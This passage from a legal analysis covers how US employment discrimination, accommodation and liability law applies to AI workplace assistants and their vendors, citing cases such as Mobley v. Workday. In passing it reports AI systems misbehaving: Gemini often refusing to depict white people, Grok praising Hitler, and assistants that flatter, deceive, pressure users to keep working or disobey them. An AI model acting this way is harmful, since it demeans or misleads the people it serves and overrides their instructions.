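A disparate-impact claim avoids the problem of intent. The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma or a passing test score for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Since 1991 the statute has set out a test with three steps:

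1. The employee must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it does, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The adjuster would challenge the rule that everyone must dictate reports to the assistant. The company's logs might show how much longer Mandarin speakers spend on corrections, but it employs so few of them that she would also need outside test results. She would have to connect the lost time to something like pay or promotion.

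The company might also say that employees can adapt. In *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit rejected bilingual workers' challenge to an English-only rule because the workers could comply with it. An employer could similarly tell staff to put "is" in their questions. That argument does not work for the adjuster, who cannot change her accent at will.

At the second step, the company can easily explain why it wants a voice assistant, but it may struggle to explain why it doesn't allow typing. At the third step, she could propose typing or a different model. In the September 2026 results, the Gemini model did better than gpt-realtime-2 for every accent, and switching to it would cut her wrong answers by about a seventh. The company could reply that the switch costs too much for such a small gain. Still, this step gives an employer a legal reason to compare how well models serve different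 groups, and a vendor whose model has a large gap between groups could lose sales.

However, a plaintiff who proves only disparate impact can recover lost pay and legal fees, but not punitive damages or damages for distress. A judge can also order the company to change the practice. Few lawyers would take such a case over one adjuster's missed bonus, so a lawsuit would probably need a group of employees.

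The federal government is not going to bring disparate-impact claims for workers. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to Orrick's *Executive order targets disparate-impact liability, promotes meritocracy* (2025). The EEOC then told its offices to close every investigation based on the theory by 30 September 2025. Seyfarth Shaw reports that the workers whose cases were closed received right-to-sue letters, and that one of them sued the agency for closing hers.

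The Justice Department went further in June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argued that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race, and that disparate-impact liability should reach only practices that suggest likely intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer can defend a practice that is merely "rational, convenient, or helpful" to its business. A voice assistant that speeds up most people's reports would easily meet that standard.

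This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. The DOJ opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. But Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that defendants will use the opinion's arguments, so the adjuster would probably face them in court.

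### Tools that some employees cannot use

Employees with disabilities have a more direct claim. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires an employer to make reasonable accommodations for a disability it knows about, unless this would cause significant difficulty or expense. An employee seeking an accommodation does not have to prove hostility or compare herself with a group. A blind claims handler whose screen reader cannot read the assistant's replies could ask for another way to do the work. So could an adjuster with a stammer if the voice assistant keeps cutting him off.

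The closest precedent involves ordinary software. Yasmin Reyazuddin, who is blind, worked for Montgomery County, Maryland. When the county opened a call centre whose software did not work with her screen reader, it gave her other duties instead of moving her there with her colleagues. In *Reyazuddin v. Montgomery County* (2015), the Fourth Circuit revived her claim under a related disability statute, and a jury later found that the county had failed to accommodate her.

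In a March 2025 complaint involving AI, the American Civil Liberties Union alleged that Intuit, a software company, had refused human captioning to a deaf Indigenous employee who was seeking promotion through an automated video interview. HireVue, which supplied the interview system, said Intuit had not used its AI assessment.

An employer can often meet its duty without changing the model, for example by letting the adjuster type. But the Act also lists modifying equipment as a possible accommodation, and accessibility faults are easier to fix for everyone than jokes about religion. A chat window that doesn't work with a screen reader probably fails every blind user who relies on it. The vendor can check a repair against published standards, and the repair improves the interface without changing the model's answers. Federal agencies must already buy accessible technology in most cases, so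 vendors have a commercial reason to make the repair.

### Employees who object to AI

Title VII also requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless doing so causes undue hardship. For decades, many courts let employers refuse if the cost was more than minimal. The Supreme Court raised that standard in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a Christian postal worker who would not work on Sundays. An employer must now show that the accommodation would result in "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". According to the *Religious Accommodations Brown Bag Outline* (2026) from OCWR, the office that handles workplace rights in Congress, inconvenience to colleagues counts only if it affects the business, and their hostility to the employee's religion does not count.

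Erin Maus, the employee with the exemption mentioned at the start, is a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist. She objected to AI on environmental and ethical grounds, consulted a lawyer and a minister, and in April 2026 asked to be excused from using it. Her employer agreed in mid-May, according to Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026). Such a request can succeed even if the employee's church does not forbid AI. *AI and the Workplace*, by the law firm Stinson, notes that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical does not tell Catholics to avoid AI, but that a Catholic employee's own sincere belief is what matters.

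Other employers have received similar requests, according to National Law Review's *The Mark of the Bot* (2026), but no employee appears to have sued over a refusal as of early December 2026. The nearest precedent involves a coal miner who objected to a hand scanner that recorded attendance because he feared it was connected with the biblical mark of the beast. His employer had let workers with injured hands use a keypad instead. Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* reports that the case ended in an award of more than half a million dollars. A lawyer told HR Dive that an employer would be similarly vulnerable if it let some staff avoid AI for non-religious reasons.

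Letting a handler write her own letters would cost the insurance company about $6,250 a year on the earlier assumptions. A company with 1,000 employees could hardly call that substantial. Exempting an engineer whose job is mostly to supervise AI coding agents would be much more expensive, because little of the job would remain. Employers may therefore find it easier to refuse such requests as they hand more work to AI.

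Some employees may object only to one model's answers. A Catholic handler might refuse to use an assistant whose answers about abortion conflict with his faith. Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use* advises employers to find out whether an objection covers one product or all AI. A narrow objection is usually easier to accommodate. The company could offer him a different assistant or block questions about abortion on his account. It does not have to choose the accommodation he prefers, so he cannot insist that the vendor change the model's answers. Even a sympathetic employer would hesitate to request that change, because a colleague with different beliefs might object to the new answers.

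## Whether employees can sue the vendor

The insurance company can meet its duties to the claims handler by giving her a different assistant, which doesn't require the vendor to change anything. If she could sue the vendor, the vendor would have its own reason to fix the model. She probably can't sue it under discrimination law. The most promising precedent, a job applicant's lawsuit against Workday, depends on an allegation that software helped decide whom to hire, whereas her assistant only drafts letters and arranges calls. Most claims outside discrimination law require a more serious injury than hers.

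### Whom Title VII covers

Title VII imposes duties on employers, employment agencies and unions. A business counts as an employer if it has at least 15 employees, and the definition also includes "any agent of such a person". The vendor may have thousands of employees, but the claims handler is not one of them, because the vendor does not pay her, set her hours or decide whether she keeps her job. The vendor is not an employment agency either. As Proskauer notes, the statute uses that term for those who regularly find workers for employers or jobs for workers.

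The vendor might still be sued as the employer's "agent". Justice Jenkins (2023), in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, reviewed the federal decisions for the California Supreme Court and found them divided. Several appeals courts have said that the word only makes employers liable for what their agents do. But those cases were all attempts to sue individual managers, and the courts thought it made little sense to exempt small businesses from the law but expose a single manager to liability.

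Other appeals courts have allowed claims against outside organisations. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance* (1982) the defendant ran a university's pension plan, and in *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984) the defendant was a personnel board that could dismiss a city's staff. Both defendants performed functions that employers normally perform themselves.

Some courts also let workers sue an organisation that interferes with their job at another employer. The Ninth Circuit refused to extend this rule to harassment in *Anderson v. Pacific Maritime Association* (2003). Dockworkers had sued an association of shipping companies over racial harassment on the docks, and the court held that the association was not responsible because its member companies ran the worksites. A software vendor does not control the insurance company's offices either, although it controls the source of the remarks.

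### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in February 2023 and named no employer as a defendant. He first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court for northern California, dismissed that version in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough facts to support it. He then argued that Workday was the employers' legal agent, and in July 2024 Lin let the case go ahead on that theory. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) and Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, describe her reasoning:

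1. The discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer.
2. An outside business is such an agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform.
3. Rejecting applicants or moving them forward is a function of that kind.
4. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did this, and did not simply apply the employers' own criteria. He often received a rejection within minutes.
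5. It makes no difference that software did the work. Lin wrote that distinguishing it from human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports.

A weak point of the theory is that a legal agent must act under the other party's control, and employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang answers that an employer keeps the right of control because it can switch off features, override a result or end the contract. But customers of almost any business software can do the same, so this argument would make most suppliers agents. Lin's theory is limited by the function the employer delegates to the supplier. She said that the supplier of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40.

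Later rulings have mostly widened the case. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let the company appeal that point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

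On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse class status for the other claims, which could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants report the same outcomes whether or not the employer had switched on one of the disputed features, which 112 employers had and nearly 500 had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the outcome was rejection or silence, which most applicants get from most employers. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

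Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated, or that Workday is an agent. Lin had to assume in the 2024 ruling that Mobley's allegations were true, and no appeals court has reviewed that ruling. Lin also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, so the agent theory has survived only for disparate impact claims.

### An assistant that takes no decision about the worker

The claims handler could not use Lin's theory as it stands. The insurance company gave the assistant one of the handler's tasks, writing letters, but none of the company's functions as an employer, such as hiring, pay or discipline.

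Chang makes a similar distinction using *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia. A journalist asked ChatGPT a question, received a false answer, and realised within about 90 minutes that it was false. Chang reasons that the journalist had delegated no decision to OpenAI, because he chose the question and judged the answer. The handler likewise reads each draft and decides whether to send it.

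She also has the wrong kind of claim, because courts generally treat harassment as intentional discrimination, not disparate impact. The loss adjuster whose accent the voice assistant mishears has a disparate-impact claim, but her assistant only transcribes reports, so its vendor has not taken over an employer's function either.

This would change if the tool started to manage people. Suppose the insurance company lets the assistant score letters, assign claims and write weekly feedback, and managers almost never change the results. Evaluating staff is a traditional function of an employer, and Chang argues that a recommendation people nearly always follow should count as a decision. The vendor might then be liable for giving Muslim employees lower scores. If the weekly feedback contained the joke about Friday prayers, the handler could argue that the vendor was harassing her while doing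 a supervisor's work. No court appears to have considered such a claim, but it would probably be the smallest extension of *Mobley* that covers harassment.

Even then, the theory would not apply to the developer of a model that the insurance company downloaded and ran itself because, as Chang points out, the developer would not have agreed to do anything on the company's behalf.

### California's broader approach

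An employer offered Kristina Raines a job as a food service aide on condition that she pass a medical screening. The screening company, U.S. Healthworks, asked for the date of her last menstrual period. She alleges that when she declined to answer, the examination ended and the employer withdrew the offer. She settled with the employer and continued her case against U.S. Healthworks.

The California Supreme Court held that the Fair Employment and Housing Act can make an employer's agent liable in its own right. The agent must be a business with at least five employees, and it must carry out, on the employer's behalf, activities that the Act regulates. The court reasoned that a specialist serving many employers is often "in the best position to implement industry-wide policies" that prevent violations. The same reasoning is the best argument for suing an AI vendor, which can correct a model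 once for all its customers. But a vendor can be liable under this holding only for work the Act regulates, such as asking job applicants medical questions, and not for work such as writing letters to policyholders.

Lin applied *Raines* to Workday in June 2026. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports two parts of the ruling that would matter to other vendors. Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers broke the law, and applicants in other states can use the California statute because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Several large AI developers are also based in California. If one of them sold a tool that appraised staff, an employee in Ohio might be able to sue the developer under California law, and the Sixth Circuit's intent standard for Title VII would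 not apply.

California's rules on automated decision systems, which took effect on 1 October 2025, define an agent as anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through such a system. This makes the agency theory much safer in California than elsewhere. The wording matches Lin's ruling and the complaint in *Mobley*, but the three drafters were hardly independent, since the regulators finished their text after Lin's 2024 order and Mobley's lawyers were writing to persuade her. Chang nevertheless treats them as independent, and so takes the match as strong evidence that the theory is sound.

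Employers must also keep data from automated decisions for four years (California Civil Rights Department, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). The rules exclude word processors, spreadsheets and similar tools unless they make a decision about an employment benefit (Ward, *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*, 2025). An assistant that drafts letters is probably excluded too.

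The Act's ban on harassment looks more useful to the handler, because it applies to employers "or any other person". But the California Supreme Court read the ban narrowly in *Carrisales v. Department of Corrections* (1999) and refused to hold a co-worker personally liable. The legislature responded by making employees liable for their own harassment, but did not mention suppliers.

### Aiding and abetting

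California, New York and New Jersey also forbid anyone, not only employers, to aid or abet employment discrimination. Jenkins left open how far California's provision extends to an employer's agents. In *Griffin v. Sirva* (2017), New York's highest court held that a business can be liable under that state's provision even if it does not employ the worker. A removals firm had dismissed two men with convictions for sexual offences, and the men blamed a larger company whose contract with the firm required criminal record checks.

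A supplier is harder to sue under employment discrimination law when the insult comes from its own staff. In *Smith v. BP Lubricants* (2021), a Black employee of a Jiffy Lube garage attended a training session run by a BP employee, who made racist remarks about him in front of his colleagues. The California Court of Appeal rejected his claim against BP under the Fair Employment and Housing Act because he had not shown that BP was helping his employer to break the law. The court let him pursue claims against BP for emotional distress and under a separate state law against discrimination by businesses.

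The claims handler would face the same difficulty at first, because her employer has done nothing unlawful when the first joke appears. Her position improves if she complains, the company tells the vendor, and neither changes anything. The company may then be breaking the law by making her use the assistant, and the vendor is supplying it knowing how it behaves. She would still have to show that this amounts to substantial help. This kind of claim encourages a vendor to deal with complaints it receives, but gives it little reason to look for unreported faults.

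### Product liability and emotional distress

Workers' compensation usually prevents employees from suing their own employer over an accidental injury, but it does not protect the maker of the equipment. A factory worker who loses a finger in a press can sue the manufacturer for a defective design. The handler might want to bring a similar claim against the vendor of her AI assistant, but product liability normally requires bodily injury or property damage, not just humiliation.

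She would also have to show that the defect lay in a product rather than in the words it produced. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself, a Florida trial judge allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app, but not about the ideas expressed in it.

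A lawyer for the handler would therefore argue that the assistant's design is defective. If the assistant stores a note that she is Muslim and uses it in unrelated replies, the vendor could have designed it not to. This would be a reasonable way to describe the defect, but she would still have no physical injury.

A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress does not usually require physical injury. The employee would have to prove that the vendor intentionally or recklessly caused her severe distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. Courts rarely find that ordinary insults meet this standard, and a claim based on a dozen mild jokes would almost certainly fail. The trainer in *Smith* also chose his own words, whereas nobody at the vendor wrote the jokes. A Jewish employee would have a better case against a vendor that knew its model was praising Hitler and left it running.

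Negligence is easier to prove than recklessness, but many states limit negligence claims for distress to people who were in physical danger or who had a special relationship with the defendant. A vendor can also cite its alignment practice in its defence. In *Walters*, the court found no negligence, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them.

Employees who sue a vendor may not be able to see its bias tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and legal privilege protected it, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The ruling lets a vendor test for bias without creating evidence against itself, but it also makes it harder for an employee to prove that the vendor knew about a fault.

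### Whether Section 230 protects the vendor

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", so a social network is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its immunity for content if it helps make that content unlawful.

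The model composed the joke about Friday prayers, which was in neither the handler's request nor anyone else's message. The vendor is therefore at least partly responsible for creating it and probably has no immunity under Section 230. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 does not protect AI-written text, and the two members of Congress who wrote the law have said the same. Their statements do not bind courts, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

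The vendor could reply that everything a model writes derives from other people's text. That argument would be convincing if the assistant had copied a policyholder's slur into a summary, though the employee would have little to complain about in that case anyway. It is much less convincing if the assistant made a new joke about her. A vendor that rents its model from another developer has a better argument, which is that the developer provided the joke. It would lose that argument if its own system prompt or stored notes had helped produce the joke.

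### How much pressure this puts on vendors

Direct lawsuits matter most to companies like Workday, whose software affects who gets a job. A vendor of a general assistant can reduce the risk of being sued directly by forbidding customers to use it for hiring or appraisals, but this doesn't address any jokes the assistant makes.

If harassment claims against vendors succeeded, they could change models much faster than claims against employers. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers like the insurance company, each with one employee in the handler's position, and could correct the model for $1 million. If a fifth of these employees sued the vendor, and each lawsuit cost it $152,500, the earlier estimate for an employer, the total would be $30.5 million, and the vendor would certainly correct the model.

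As the law stands, few lawyers would take such a case. If five of the 1,000 employees sued and the vendor spent $50,000 getting each claim dismissed, the total would be $250,000, a quarter of the cost of the repair. With these illustrative figures, the repair would pay for itself only if it prevented 20 such lawsuits.

The employers have a stronger legal reason to act, but each would rather spend $1,300 on changing and testing its system prompt than argue with the vendor. Together they would spend $1.3 million, which is more than it would cost the vendor to correct the model for everyone. Pressure through employers will therefore reach the vendor mainly when this workaround fails or when many customers complain about the same fault.

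## Complaints from opposing sides about a tool's values

A vendor's customers may complain about different faults. Suppose a white colleague of the claims handler asks the assistant for a letter about a burglary in a wealthy suburb, and the draft includes a paragraph advising him to reflect on his racial privilege. If this happened often enough, he could bring the same kind of claim as she could. The company would then have one employee complaining that the assistant demeans a minority and another complaining that it lectures white people.

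AI products have drawn complaints from opposing sides. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people because the chatbot had drawn Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms and had often refused to draw white people. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. Seventeen months after Google stopped the feature, the Grok chatbot praised Hitler.

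### One rule for majorities and minorities

Until recently, the white colleague might have faced a stricter test in some courts. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's Department of Youth Services, which promoted a lesbian woman to a job Ames wanted, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The Sixth Circuit rejected her claim because it required majority-group plaintiffs to show "background circumstances", meaning extra evidence that theirs was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that requirement (SCOTUSblog, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*). Justice Jackson wrote that the statute "draws no distinctions between majority-group plaintiffs and minority-group plaintiffs".

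*Ames* was about promotion and demotion, but harassment claims rest on the same sentence of Title VII, so courts cannot hold a plaintiff to a higher standard because he is white. Under *Oncale* they still consider the social context of a remark, so a slur with a history of violence behind it can be more severe than the phrase "white fragility".

### Mandatory diversity training

No court appears to have considered an AI tool that lectures staff. Several have ruled on diversity training, which employers also require and some employees also find offensive.

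The training in *Young v. Colorado Department of Corrections* (2024), a Tenth Circuit case, most resembles an AI tool. Joshua Young, a sergeant at a state prison, had to complete several online modules at his own computer, using materials from the state's health department. According to Young, the materials included a glossary that described race as a concept created to justify the oppression of people of color by white people, and "white fragility" as white people's defensiveness about racial injustice. He complained, the prison service refused to investigate, and he resigned.

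The Tenth Circuit called the content "troubling on many levels" and accepted that Young had plausibly alleged harassment based on race. He lost because he had described only one training and no insults from colleagues or supervisors. He sued again with a longer complaint and lost in the Tenth Circuit's second *Young* decision (2026). The court noted that the materials included a statement that staff did not need to change their beliefs, and that Young did not claim anyone had called him a racist in the four months before he left. He said the training made him second-guess himself about using force and searching for contraband, but the court saw "only hesitation" and no change to his job.

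Zack De Piero, a white writing professor at Penn State, relied on 12 incidents over three and a half years, but Judge Wendy Beetlestone ruled in March 2025 that they were neither frequent nor severe enough to support his claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Penn State Beats White Employee's Suit Over Anti-Racism Training* (2025). He lost his remaining retaliation claims a month later, according to Law360's *A Look At Employer Wins In Title VII Suits Over DEI Training* (2025). At the appeal hearing in March 2026, at least one of the three judges seemed to favour a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Judge Open to Trial in Penn State DEI Training Suit* (2026). The Third Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December.

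Employees have had more success in court when their colleagues used the language of the training. Leslie Chislett, a manager in New York City's education department, said that subordinates called her "racist" and "white and fragile", and that colleagues accused her of speaking from white privilege. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that a jury could find this a consistent pattern of harassment, according to Mayer Brown's *Decision Alert* (2026). The court said that training can support a claim if it discusses a race "with a constant drumbeat of essentialist, deterministic, and negative language", according to Bloomberg Government's *Implicit Bias Training Ruling Gives Anti-DEI Plaintiffs Foothold* (2025). It did not treat mandatory bias training as unlawful in itself. Chislett's claims over her demotion and resignation failed.

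Joshua Diemert, a white man, worked for a Seattle programme that gives residents discounts on their utility bills. Trainers told city staff that "racism is in white people's DNA", according to *Seattle's equity training lands city in trial over race-based workplace claims* (Santiago, 2026). A trial judge ruled for the city in February 2025. On appeal, the Justice Department (2025) argued that the judge had held Diemert to a higher standard because he belongs to a racial majority. The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, filed a brief supporting the city. On 28 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived his harassment claims, ruling that they could go forward because of the disparaging remarks people had made to him about being white, as Law360's *White Worker Gets 2nd Chance In Race Training Bias Suit* reports. He must still prove his case at trial. The decision weakens Penn State's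 position, because Beetlestone had relied on the overturned Seattle ruling.

A required AI tool could easily be worse than any of this training in terms of frequency. Young attended once, whereas the insurance company's staff use the assistant all day. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit suggested that a continuing commitment to such training might one day support a claim. The claims handler's dozen jokes in two months were 21 times as frequent as De Piero's incidents. But both Chislett and Diemert had colleagues who made remarks about their race, whereas only one person may ever see an assistant's remarks. The white colleague's claim would become much stronger if people in the office started repeating the assistant's remarks to him.

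Young has asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, and the Court does not appear to have decided whether to do so. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative and libertarian legal group, his petition argues that racial hostility in training is enough to support a claim if the employer requires the training. If the Court agreed, the ruling would help the Muslim claims handler as much as the white colleague, because her employer also requires her to use the tool that produces the offensive remarks, and after *Ames* she could rely on the same rule.

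The EEOC is sympathetic to claims like Young's. In March 2025 it published *What You Should Know About DEI-Related Discrimination at Work*, which advises that diversity training can create a hostile work environment, depending on its content and context. It added that an employee who opposes such training for specific reasons may be protected from retaliation. Young cited the agency's view, and the Tenth Circuit assumed it was correct but still ruled against him. Lucas has named both unlawful diversity programmes and religious harassment as priorities, so her agency might be interested in either employee at the insurance company.

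### Gender identity and pronouns

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that if an employer fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex made the difference. The cases all concerned dismissals, and Gorsuch expressly declined to address bathrooms and locker rooms.

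The EEOC applied *Bostock* to harassment in its 2024 guidance, which it has since rescinded. One of its examples of harassment was repeatedly and intentionally using a pronoun that does not match an employee's known gender identity. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk struck out these passages in a Texas ruling in May 2025. He read *Bostock* as protecting people from being fired for being gay or transgender, but not as requiring employers to accommodate choices that follow from that status, such as pronouns.

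Kacsmaryk's ruling removed the agency's advice but does not bind other courts. Staff at a Georgia prison kept addressing Tyler Copeland, a transgender man and a sergeant there, as a woman after he had told them he was a man. In *Copeland v. Georgia Department of Corrections* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that a jury could find this treatment severe or pervasive.

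An assistant might call a transgender woman "he" because it has read an old personnel record, which is a clerical error if it happens once. If she corrects the record and the assistant still writes "he" in every meeting summary, she has grounds to complain that the error is frequent and that her whole team sees it. She would have a better case if a manager had written a system prompt telling the assistant to use pronouns that match sex at birth, because that would be the employer's own policy. Courts could disagree about whether *Bostock* forbids such a policy.

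A Christian colleague might object if the assistant did use her pronouns, because it would put them in emails that he has to sign. This would hardly count as harassment of him, but he could ask for a religious accommodation. John Kluge, a music teacher in Indiana, called all his students by their last names to avoid using transgender students' new first names. His school allowed this at first but withdrew its permission after complaints. In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit held that a jury should decide whether the practice had caused the school undue hardship.

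This kind of compromise is easier with software, because the assistant could draft the Christian employee's emails with names in place of pronouns and would probably slip less often than a teacher would. It should do this for everyone he writes about, because if it avoided pronouns only for the transgender employee, she would have good reason to feel singled out.

### Faults that discrimination law does not cover

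Many things people dislike about AI tools have nothing to do with a protected characteristic. The table below shows how federal discrimination law treats some common faults.

| Fault | Does the law cover it? | When the answer might change |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse about race, religion, sex or another protected characteristic | Yes, if severe or pervasive | The employee asked for it |
| Political opinions | No | The remark is really about the employee's religion or race |
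| False statements | No | One protected group gets many more wrong answers |
| Flattery | No | The compliments are sexual and unwelcome |
| Manipulation, such as pressure to keep working | No | The pressure is to adopt or give up a religion |
| Disobeying the user | No | The tool refuses one protected group more often |

An assistant that argued for higher taxes in every reply would be maddening for a conservative employee, but he would have no claim under Title VII. The law is harder to apply when a political opinion overlaps with a religious belief. If the assistant told a Catholic employee that opponents of abortion hate women, it would be expressing a political view, but a jury might also see an insult to her faith. If it told everyone who asked about the company's health plan the same thing, she would find it harder to show that it had said so because of her religion.

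Vendors also face little risk under discrimination law if a model deceives everyone equally. A vendor could eliminate every remark in the first row of the table and still sell a model that invents policy numbers, praises bad work and ignores instructions. Buyers would need other legal tools, such as contract terms or consumer law, to deal with these faults.

Some state and local laws protect political belief or activity. The District of Columbia bans discrimination based on political affiliation, and Seattle bans discrimination based on political ideology. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and New York protects certain political activities outside work. But these laws mainly cover employers who punish people for their politics, and an employee who merely reads an assistant's opinions has not been punished.

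Connecticut and roughly a dozen other states have laws that come closer. They generally forbid employers from punishing staff for refusing to attend meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions, and Connecticut's also covers electronic messages. A stray political remark in a letter about a burst pipe would probably fall outside these laws, because the letter's main purpose is to settle a claim and the opinion may not be the employer's. An employee would have a much stronger argument if the company had put its own politics in the system prompt and then disciplined him for refusing to use the assistant.

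British law protects more beliefs. The Equality Act covers philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and in *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021) the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that these include the belief that sex is biological and cannot change. The Act also protects transgender people through the characteristic of gender reassignment. Employees on both sides of an argument about pronouns could therefore complain about an AI tool, but both would face the problem that the tool is not a "person". Australia's Fair Work Act covers political opinion but, like the American state laws, mostly concerns employers who dismiss or otherwise penalise someone.

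### Choosing a setting for everyone

One instruction would satisfy both the claims handler, who wants no jokes about Islam, and her white colleague, who wants no advice about his privilege. It would tell the assistant not to comment on a user's race, religion, sex or other personal traits unless the user asks. It would still have to let the assistant use such facts for a task, such as rescheduling the handler's calls around Friday prayers.

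Banning an assistant from discussing these subjects would do more harm than good. A personnel officer investigating a complaint of racism has to write about race, and an assistant that refused to discuss it would be useless for that work. The company might also exempt some departments, which would give their staff a better tool than everyone else.

Federal agencies now seek neutrality in some AI contracts, but it is hard to define. Employees may disagree about whether calling a transgender woman "she" is ordinary politeness or a political statement. Presenting both sides does not always help, since a Black employee who asks for a summary of the history of slavery may be offended if the assistant adds arguments in favour of slavery.

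Title VII does not require employers to be neutral. Hewlett-Packard put up posters celebrating diversity, including gay employees, in an Idaho office. Richard Peterson, a devout Christian who worked there, posted Bible verses condemning homosexuality where his colleagues would see them. The company fired him after he refused to take them down unless it removed its posters. In *Peterson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2004), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the company. *Groff* has since made it harder for employers to refuse a religious accommodation, but an employer would still have a strong argument that it need not display messages attacking some of its staff.

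An employer takes a bigger risk when it punishes someone for objecting. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived a lawsuit by two flight attendants who say Alaska Airlines fired them for opposing its support for LGBTQ+ rights. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Reopens Alaska Airlines Workers' Religious Bias Suit*, the court saw a plausible dispute about whether their religious beliefs were the reason they were fired. The insurance company could have its assistant use colleagues' chosen pronouns, but it should be careful about disciplining an employee who objects on religious grounds.

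Letting employees choose their own settings works well for text that only they will read. Each could give the assistant a name and pronouns to use for them, or turn off its jokes. An employee who turned on an irreverent style would also struggle to argue later that its jokes were unwelcome. But the company cannot leave every setting to the user, because staff send much of what the assistant writes to other people. If an employee picks the irreverent style and forwards a joke about a colleague's religion, the company has an ordinary case of co-worker harassment. The company also cannot choose settings based on employees' race, for example by removing remarks about privilege only from white employees' accounts.

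The safest assistant is probably one that doesn't comment on users' personal traits by default, lets users choose how it refers to them, and discusses race, religion or gender when the work requires it. An employer can ask a vendor for this without either having to decide who is right about privilege or pronouns. The law therefore gives vendors some reason to build models that comment less on their users, but little reason to build models that agree with one side.

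## Free speech limits on harassment law and on AI output

A private employer can ask for an AI assistant that doesn't comment on its users' race or religion, but a government that demanded one might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government restriction and doesn't bind private companies. An insurance company, for example, can ban jokes from its letters, buy the blandest assistant on the market, or cancel the contract because a director dislikes the assistant's tone.

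But courts are part of the government. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury awarded a city commissioner $500,000 for libel over a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment applied even though a private individual brought the lawsuit, because a state court was imposing the penalty. So if a judge orders the insurance company to pay the claims handler damages for an assistant's words, the company can object that the government is punishing speech. A vendor can make the same objection to a statute that limits what its models may write.

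The First Amendment binds public employers directly, but under *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) they may control what employees write as part of their duties. A state agency could therefore keep jokes out of its official letters.

### Whether harassment law restricts too much speech

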